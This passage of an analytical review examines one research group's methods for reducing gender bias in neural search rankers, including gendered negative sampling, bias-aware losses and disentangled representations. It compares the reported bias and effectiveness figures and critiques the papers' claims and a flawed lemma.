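The method made the vocabulary of the top results for female and male queries more similar. The difference fell by 36% for emotion, 18% for cognition, 12% for personal concerns and 7% for drives. The 36% reduction was small in absolute terms, because emotion words originally made up 3.15% of words for female queries and 2.90% for male ones. The larger differences, in cognition and personal concerns, mostly remained. Some of the remaining difference may be legitimate, since the queries are still about different subjects.

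On the 1,765 neutral queries, the word-count version of ARaB, which measures the net male lean, fell 18%, from 0.072 to 0.059. The LIWC measure of the same lean fell only 6%. On the 215 socially sensitive queries, ARaB fell from 0.029 to 0.019. Bigdeli and colleagues call the ARaB reductions significant but do not report a test for them.

The experiments also include no comparison with unmatched generated pairs, so the improvement could come from the matching, from more equal numbers of men and women, or from adding generated text. The 22 numbers do not include counts of male and female words, so any effect of the matching on ARaB must be indirect.

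### Choosing gendered negative samples

A ranker also learns from passages labelled irrelevant, called negative samples. In *A Light-weight Strategy for Restraining Gender Biases in Neural Rankers* (2022), Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues changed only how these samples are chosen. Training programs usually pick them at random from BM25's top 1,000 passages for a query, excluding any with a relevance judgement. Bigdeli and colleagues used 20 negative samples per query and chose some for their gendered wording.

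Their method sorts the candidates by how gendered they are. A parameter, λ, sets the share of negatives taken from the top of that list, and the rest are random. At λ = 0.6, each query gets the 12 most gendered candidates and 8 random ones. Because training lowers the scores of negative samples, the ranker learns to treat gendered wording as a sign of irrelevance.

If λ is too high, the ranker learns to avoid gendered text instead of learning relevance. With BERT-base, MRR@10 on the development queries fell as λ rose, and the drop became significant above 0.6. Bigdeli and colleagues therefore chose 0.6.

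On the 1,765 neutral queries, this setting cut BERT-base's word-count ARaB by about a quarter, from 0.1281 to 0.0967. NFaiRR, which is higher when passages are more neutral, rose from 0.776 to 0.867. In an example Seyedsalehi and colleagues give in the monograph, a passage that portrays governors as men fell from second place to 88th for the query "How important is a governor?".

The presence version of ARaB fell much less, from 0.0956 to 0.0864. On the 215 sensitive queries it hardly changed, from 0.0157 to 0.0156, even though NFaiRR rose from 0.878 to 0.955. The method removes a great deal of gendered text, but male words can still outnumber female ones in what is left, because it selects negatives that are gendered in either direction and so pushes down passages about women as well as men.

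Rebalancing the training data could hurt results for queries that need a gendered answer. Bigdeli and colleagues measured bias only on neutral queries and did not report effectiveness separately for gendered ones. The development queries include both kinds, but the 2021 classifier labelled only about 7% of such queries as gendered, so even a large loss on them would barely lower the average.

Seyedsalehi objects more broadly that removing or altering biased training examples can discard information about relevance. The thesis's training schedule keeps every example and moves from neutral to biased documents. It sorts the examples by the gender bias of their relevant passage, divides them into equal buckets, and uses a bell curve to set the chance of drawing from each bucket. The ranker should then learn to estimate relevance reliably before it is exposed to much bias. Seyedsalehi reports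 that this reduces bias, especially when combined with other methods.

### Whether effectiveness is maintained

The group says these remedies reduce bias while maintaining effectiveness. Bigdeli goes further in the master's thesis *Exploration and Mitigation of Stereotypical Gender Biases in Information Retrieval Systems* (2022), which brings together several of the studies, and says that the de-biased judgements keep the "same level" of effectiveness. The table gives the scores before and after each change, with a dash where the paper has no figure.

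| Method and ranker | ARaB, 1,765 neutral queries | MRR@10, 1,765 neutral queries | MRR@10, development queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs, BERT-base | 0.072 → 0.059 | – | 0.3080 → 0.3002 |
| Matched pairs, BERT-Tiny | 0.076 → 0.047 | 0.219 → 0.199 | – |
| Gendered negatives, BERT-base | 0.1281 → 0.0967 | 0.3494 → 0.3266 | 0.3688 → 0.3583 |
| Gendered negatives, DistilRoBERTa | 0.1178 → 0.0856 | 0.3382 → 0.3152 | 0.3598 → 0.3475 |
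| Gendered negatives, ELECTRA | 0.1273 → 0.0949 | 0.3265 → 0.3018 | 0.3332 → 0.3351 |

The claim is roughly right on the development queries, where losses were at most 3.4%, ELECTRA gained slightly, and no change was statistically significant. But a non-significant loss can still be real. In both studies, the group strengthened the intervention until the loss became significant and then went back to the previous setting, which selects the largest loss that the test failed to detect.

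The results were less favourable on the neutral queries, which the group used to measure the fall in bias. With gendered negatives, all three rankers lost between 6.5% and 7.6% of their MRR@10. BERT-Base lost 0.023, about twice the difference between BERT-Base and BERT-Large in Rekabsaz and Schedl's comparison. With matched pairs, BERT-Tiny lost 9%. Bigdeli and colleagues write that bias fell without a significant loss in effectiveness, but their table for these queries shows no significance tests. The three rankers answered the same queries, so their results are not independent, but losses of such similar size are hard to attribute to chance.

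A likely reason is that some neutral queries have gendered answers. Seyedsalehi gives the example of "rsm meaning home care", one of the 215 sensitive queries. RSM is a medical assistance programme that, according to the relevant passage, serves pregnant women and women with breast or cervical cancer. A ranker that has learned to avoid gendered text will tend to rank this passage lower, although it is the right answer.

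The best evidence for the group's claim comes from the same thesis, in which Seyedsalehi applied the negative-sampling method to MiniLM with two negatives per query instead of 20. On the 1,765 queries, ARaB fell from 0.0721 to 0.0136 while MRR@10 rose from 0.2673 to 0.2737. On the 215 queries, ARaB fell from 0.1374 to 0.0147 and MRR@10 stayed at 0.160. The method can therefore reduce bias without reducing effectiveness, although MiniLM started well below the BERT-base score of 0.3494 and may have had less effectiveness to lose.

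Before any remedy, BERT-base had an ARaB of 0.128 in the 2022 study and 0.072 in the 2023 study, on the same queries and with the same type of measure. That difference is larger than the reduction either remedy achieved with this model. It may come from the training set-up or from details of the measurement. Neither paper reports repeated training runs, which would show how much ARaB and MRR@10 vary by chance on the same data.

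## Changing the query, the loss and the representation

Bagheri's group has also tried to reduce bias without changing the training examples. The earliest method rewrites the user's query. The later ones change the loss, the ranker's internal representation of the text, or the weight of each training example.

### Choosing less gendered words for the query

Researchers often assume that reducing a search system's bias makes its results less relevant. Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2021), in *On the Orthogonality of Bias and Utility in Ad hoc Retrieval*, tested this assumption with BM25 on four standard collections: Robust04 (news articles), Gov2 (US government web pages), and ClueWeb09 and ClueWeb12 (general web pages).

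They started from pseudo-relevance feedback, an old technique that runs a search, treats the top results as relevant, adds their most distinctive words to the query and searches again. If those results are full of gendered words, some will end up in the new query. Bigdeli and colleagues therefore rerank the first results before taking any words from them:

Rel_debiased(d) = (1 − λ) Rel(d) − λ Bias(d)

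Rel(d) is the document's relevance score, Bias(d) is its gender bias, and λ sets the balance between them. If λ is 0.5, a document with relevance 0.9 and bias 0.6 scores 0.15, while one with relevance 0.7 and bias 0.1 scores 0.30 and ranks higher. The system then takes ten words from the new top ten documents to expand the query. The user never sees this reranked list, so a gendered document can still come first in the final results if it matches the expanded query well.

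Compared with ordinary feedback, word-count ARaB fell by 29.5% on Robust04 (from 0.61 to 0.43), 36% on ClueWeb09, 45% on ClueWeb12 and 53.8% on Gov2 (from 0.39 to 0.18). The new scores were also lower than those of BM25 without expansion. Mean average precision, which rewards placing relevant documents high in the list, did not change significantly. On Robust04, 78% of queries became less biased and 18% became more biased.

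Bigdeli and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between bias and relevance "does not necessarily always hold", and their results support this cautious claim. But they used the collections' standard queries without removing those for which gendered results might be appropriate, such as "anorexia nervosa bulimia".

In an example from Bigdeli and colleagues, ordinary feedback adds the word "women" to the query "symptoms of heart attack", and the bias-aware version does not. They say such words do not seem necessary for retrieval, though this one may be necessary for medical reasons. Chest pain is the most common symptom in both sexes, but women are more likely than men to also have others, such as nausea, breathlessness or jaw pain. The query is gender-neutral by the group's definition, yet a complete answer has to mention women. Losing that information would improve the score on a bias measure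 that counts gendered words.

The method also works only with rankers like BM25, as Seyedsalehi and colleagues note in the disentanglement paper. For neural rankers, the group changed the loss function.

### Penalising gendered passages in the loss

The 2022 loss by SeyedSalehi and colleagues adds one term to the standard margin loss:

L = max(0, m − Φ(q, d⁺) + Φ(q, d⁻) + Ψ(d⁻))

Ψ(d⁻) is the gender bias of the irrelevant passage. If the margin m is 1, the relevant passage scores 3 and the irrelevant one scores 1.5, the ordinary loss is zero and the ranker learns nothing from this triple. If the irrelevant passage has a bias of 0.8, the loss becomes 0.3 and training pushes the two scores further apart. Gendered irrelevant passages must therefore score further below the relevant one than neutral passages do.

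SeyedSalehi and colleagues considered penalising relevant passages too, but decided against it because MS MARCO has only 1.06 relevant passages per query on average. They argued that a ranker can't learn what relevance is if it is penalised for favouring the only correct answer. The concern is reasonable, but the formula they rejected would have favoured gendered relevant passages. It subtracts Ψ(d⁺) from the relevant passage's score, which increases the loss, so training would have raised that score to compensate.

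They tested the loss with five small language models. On the 1,765 neutral queries, MRR@10 changed by between −4.1% and +2.7%. Word-count ARaB fell by 14% with DistilRoBERTa and by 7–8% with ALBERT and ELECTRA, but did not fall with BERT-Mini or BERT-Tiny. The LIWC measure fell by 3–8% with all five. The method takes little compute and does little harm to relevance, but it reduces bias only modestly.

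Seyedsalehi and colleagues did test a penalty on relevant passages in the later manuscript on regularization. They corrected the sign so that the ranker learns less from gendered passages. The table shows changes in MRR@10 and word-count ARaB, averaged over five training runs.

| Ranker and query set | Penalty on irrelevant passages: MRR, ARaB | Penalty on relevant passages: MRR, ARaB |
|---|---|---|
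| BERT-Mini, 215 | −3.5%, −15.0% | +10.7%, −59.5% |
| BERT-Mini, 1,765 | −7.7%, −30.3% | +1.1%, −64.5% |
| ELECTRA-small, 215 | −9.4%, −68.7% | +13.4%, −75.8% |
| ELECTRA-small, 1,765 | −18.1%, −84.9% | +3.4%, −71.6% |

Penalising relevant passages gave better relevance in all four tests and better ARaB scores in three, which contradicts the reasoning behind the 2022 loss.

However, the printed formula can't be the one that produced these results. It sets Ψ to 1 for a passage with only female words and −1 for one with only male words. Since Ψ is a penalty, the formula would demote text about women and promote text about men. But the male lean fell, so the experiments presumably used a different formula, such as one with the absolute value of Ψ.

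Results in the manuscript's appendix suggest that the choice of ranking loss can matter as much as the bias penalty. BERT-Mini trained without a penalty on a pointwise loss, which judges each passage separately instead of comparing pairs, had an ARaB of 0.05 and an MRR of 0.19 on the 215 queries. The penalty on relevant passages lowered the pairwise version's ARaB from 0.17 to about 0.07, with an MRR of about 0.20. With ELECTRA-small on the 1,765 queries, however, the pointwise version was more biased than the pairwise one before any penalty was added.

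Seyedsalehi and colleagues also varied the strength of the penalty from 0.1 to 5. As the penalty rose, the results became more neutral and MRR steadily declined. *Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture* (2025), from outside the group, reports a similar pattern on the 1,765 queries for a ranker with an adjustable gender control, though the loss of relevance was slight. The 2021 finding therefore seems to hold for mild interventions, while strong ones reduce relevance.

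### Separating gender from content

The 2025 disentanglement method changes what the ranker can use for scoring. It splits the cross-encoder's vector for a query and passage, E, into a content part, E_r, and a gender part, E_g. One small network predicts relevance from E_r, and another predicts the gender of the text from E_g. They train together on a combined loss:

L = a · L_rank(E_r) + b · L_gender(E_g)

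L_rank is the usual margin loss, L_gender is the error in predicting gender, and a and b are adjustable weights. At search time, the ranker uses only E_r.

The loss rewards E_g for containing gender information but does not penalise E_r for containing it too. Seyedsalehi and colleagues present this as a strength, because the ranker can keep whatever gender information it needs to judge relevance. It also means the separation may be incomplete.

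The researchers' own test suggests that the content part of the vector, which is supposed to be free of gender, still carries gender stereotypes. They measured how strongly the vectors associate women with the arts and men with science, where a larger number means a stronger stereotype. With MiniLM, the score fell from 0.482 for the original vector to 0.368 for the content part. With BERT-Mini, it fell from 0.256 to 0.214. Most of the association remained in both cases.

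The ranking results depend on the language model:

| Ranker and query set | MRR@10 | Word-count ARaB | NFaiRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM, 215 | 0.160 → 0.188 | 0.137 → 0.046 | 0.811 → 0.866 |
| MiniLM, 1,765 | 0.267 → 0.297 | 0.072 → 0.013 | 0.707 → 0.762 |
| BERT-Mini, 215 | 0.166 → 0.140 | 0.106 → 0.013 | 0.827 → 0.858 |
| BERT-Mini, 1,765 | 0.248 → 0.192 | 0.056 → 0.035 | 0.730 → 0.757 |

With MiniLM, the method improved both relevance and fairness. With BERT-Mini, it reduced MRR by 16% on the smaller query set, which the paper calls a slight drop, and by 22% on the larger one. The abstract's claim that disentanglement matches the effectiveness of baseline models is therefore true only for MiniLM.

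The method worked well for the query "what body fat percentage is healthy". Two of the original ranker's top three passages were about girls only. After disentanglement, all three covered both sexes, which is more useful to someone who hasn't specified a sex.

Seyedsalehi and colleagues also tested gendered queries, which most of the group's bias-reduction studies leave out. MRR@10 rose from 0.394 to 0.409 for male queries and from 0.318 to 0.351 for female ones, so the gap shrank from 19% of the male score to 14%. Scores rose for both, so removing gender did not damage queries that depend on it, at least for this ranker.

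In an appendix, they did force gender out of the content part, using an adversary much like AdvBert's. With MiniLM on the 215 queries, ARaB rose from 0.046 to 0.124. With BERT-Mini it rose from 0.013 to 0.208, about twice the level of the untreated ranker. The paper suggests that some queries need gender information, which could explain a loss of relevance but not why the results leaned further towards men.

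The older method of choosing gendered negative samples also compares well with disentanglement. With MiniLM on the 215 queries, it had better ARaB (0.015) and NFaiRR (0.960) scores and kept MRR steady, though disentanglement had a higher MRR (0.188). Combining the two methods reduced ARaB slightly further, to 0.010, but lowered MRR to 0.147.

### Giving difficult examples less weight

Most of these methods need a gender score or label for every training passage. *Self-Paced Fair Ranking with Loss as a Proxy for Bias*, by Le, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, describes a method intended to work without one. Zihayat's laboratory lists the paper in the proceedings of WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining, and names Bagheri as the fourth author on its *Bias Mitigation* page. The details here come from an anonymised manuscript on the group's server.

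The method gives each training triple x a weight based on its current loss:

w(x) = 1 − λ · ℓ̂(x)

ℓ̂(x) is the triple's loss, rescaled so that the lowest in the batch is 0 and the highest is about 1. If λ is 0.8, the easiest triple has a weight of 1 and the hardest about 0.2. λ then falls steadily to zero, so by the end of training all triples count equally.

The method assumes that biased examples tend to be harder to learn, so the ranker should learn relevance from easy ones first. The manuscript cites as evidence the group's earlier finding that female queries share fewer words with their relevant passages than male queries do. But this finding suggests that the method gives less weight early in training to female queries, which rankers already answer less well. The manuscript does not report results for gendered queries, so it is unclear whether the method widens that gap.

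*Self-Paced Fair Ranking with Loss as a Proxy for Bias* also includes a theorem that is supposed to rule this out. It defines the gender loss gap, G, as the average loss on triples with female relevant passages minus the average loss on those with male ones. According to the theorem, the size of G never increases from one training step to the next. The proof relies on this lemma:

⟨∇G, ∇L⟩ = λ · Cov(s, ℓ̂ ‖∇ℓ‖²)

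The left side shows, to a first approximation, how a training step changes the gap G. A positive value means that G falls. On the right, s is 1 for female triples and −1 for male ones, and Cov is the covariance.

The lemma is false. When λ is 0, every triple has the same weight, so the method is just ordinary training. The right side is then 0, which would mean that ordinary training never changes the gap to first order. But let g_f and g_m be the average gradients for female and male triples, and suppose there are equal numbers of each. Then ∇G is g_f − g_m, ∇L is (g_f + g_m)/2, and their product is

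(‖g_f‖² − ‖g_m‖²) / 2

This is zero only if the two gradients have the same length. For example, if a ranker has a single parameter, with g_f = 1 and g_m = 2, the average gradient is 1.5, and a step of size 0.1 lowers the parameter by 0.15. The female loss falls by 0.15 and the male loss by 0.30. If the female loss was already higher, the gap grows, which contradicts the theorem.

The λ term also seems to have the wrong sign. The weights reduce the influence of high-loss triples, so if female triples have higher losses, the weighting should slow their improvement and tend to widen the gap.

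Even a correct theorem would establish little about bias in search results. The manuscript asserts that ARaB, NFaiRR and the LIWC measure follow the loss gap, but these measures count words in the results for neutral queries. A ranker could have equal losses on male and female triples and still return passages about men for every neutral query. The case for self-paced training therefore depends on the experiments.

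### Which method works best

The manuscript compares self-paced training with five older methods. One is CODER, a ranker by George Zerveas and colleagues that scores a set of candidates together and has a loss term penalising high scores for gendered passages. The table also includes the group's training schedule from *Bias-Aware Curriculum Sampling For Fair Ranking* (2025), by Seyedsalehi, Le and colleagues, in which training starts with neutral passages. All figures are for the top ten results and use the word-count version of ARaB.

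| Method | 215 queries: MRR, ARaB, NFaiRR | 1,765 queries: MRR, ARaB, NFaiRR |
|---|---|---|
| Bias-aware loss | 0.182, 0.149, 0.821 | 0.259, 0.095, 0.729 |
| Gendered negatives | 0.182, 0.094, 0.909 | 0.256, 0.076, 0.820 |
| AdvBert | 0.175, 0.105, 0.875 | 0.202, 0.226, 0.713 |
| CODER | 0.001, 0.017, 0.965 | 0.0001, 0.037, 0.840 |
| Disentanglement | 0.186, 0.307, 0.812 | 0.257, 0.415, 0.732 |
| Self-paced training | 0.208, 0.008, 0.880 | 0.288, 0.072, 0.779 |
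| Neutral-first schedule | 0.199, 0.038, 0.913 | 0.267, 0.006, 0.838 |

Self-paced training has the highest MRR on both sets and the lowest ARaB on the smaller one. The manuscript says that self-paced training consistently reduces bias more than every older method except CODER, but gendered negatives have a better NFaiRR on both sets. The neutral-first schedule, which the manuscript leaves out of its comparison, is more neutral than self-paced training on both sets and has a far lower ARaB on the larger one.

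The comparison with the older methods may be unfair. The figures for the bias-aware loss, gendered negatives, AdvBert and CODER are identical in both papers, so the group apparently did not rerun these methods for the second paper, even though it used a smaller, two-layer BERT and the first mainly used BERT-Mini.

CODER's scores are especially doubtful. Randomly shuffling a thousand candidates that include one relevant passage would give an expected MRR@10 of about 0.003, which is better than CODER's 0.001. Both papers also report a lower MRR for CODER at rank 20 than at rank 10 on the 215 queries, which is impossible because extending the list cannot lower MRR. The group says in the disentanglement paper that the researchers who developed the baseline methods confirmed the very low values. But *Predictive Uncertainty-based Bias Mitigation in Ranking* (2023), from outside the group, describes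 a ranker with a neutrality loss, apparently CODER, as stable and competitive on the same 215 queries.

AdvBert's results vary just as widely. Its MRR on the 215 queries is 0.175 in the table but 0.043 with BERT-Mini and 0.009 with MiniLM in the disentanglement paper. In 2022, SeyedSalehi and colleagues found that AdvBert reduced MRR by 20–25% with BERT-Mini, compared with about 7% for their own loss function, but that AdvBert reduced bias more overall.

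Disentanglement has the worst ARaB score in the table, 0.307 on the 215 queries. In its own paper, it scored 0.046 with MiniLM and 0.013 with BERT-Mini. The manuscript doesn't explain the difference.

Differences in training set-up probably account for much of this. The group has tested the penalty on irrelevant passages three times with BERT-Mini on the 215 queries, and even the untreated ranker's ARaB varied enormously:

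| Study | Untreated: MRR, ARaB | With the penalty: MRR, ARaB |
|---|---|---|
| Bias-aware loss, 2022 | 0.203, 0.006 | 0.188, 0.005 |
| Disentanglement, 2025 | 0.166, 0.106 | 0.171, 0.103 |
| Regularization manuscript | 0.18, 0.17 | 0.17, 0.14 |

The untreated ranker was more than 25 times as biased in the last study as in the first, and the penalty's effect is tiny compared with that difference.

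Percentage changes also mean very little when the starting value is close to zero. The 2022 paper reports a 94% reduction in one version of ARaB for BERT-Mini, but the value fell from 0.008 to roughly zero. Results for AdvBert with BERT-Tiny also vary between papers. On the 215 queries, its word-count ARaB went from a female lean of −0.031 to a small male lean of 0.009 in the bias-aware loss paper. In the negative-sampling paper, a male lean fell by about a third, from 0.0356 to 0.0245, and in the 2023 paper on relevance judgements it nearly doubled, from 0.005 to 0.009.

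The tables do not support ranking the methods across papers. Comparisons between treated and untreated rankers within one paper are more reliable, especially when the paper averages several training runs, as the regularization manuscript does.

### Larger models

The rankers in these experiments are small by current standards. BERT-Tiny has about 4 million parameters, and BERT-base, among the largest the group has used, has about 110 million. Rankers built on large language models often have billions, and many can follow written instructions, so an operator could simply ask for balanced results. The group's findings may not apply to these larger rankers.

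*Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* compares six newer rerankers, some of which write out their reasoning before judging a passage. Reasoning neither improved nor harmed fairness, and all six models had fairness scores between 0.33 and 0.35. However, the study used data from the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track, which concerns fairness of exposure, while Bagheri's group studies gendered wording. If such rerankers were run on the 1,765 neutral queries, their results could be compared directly with the group's.
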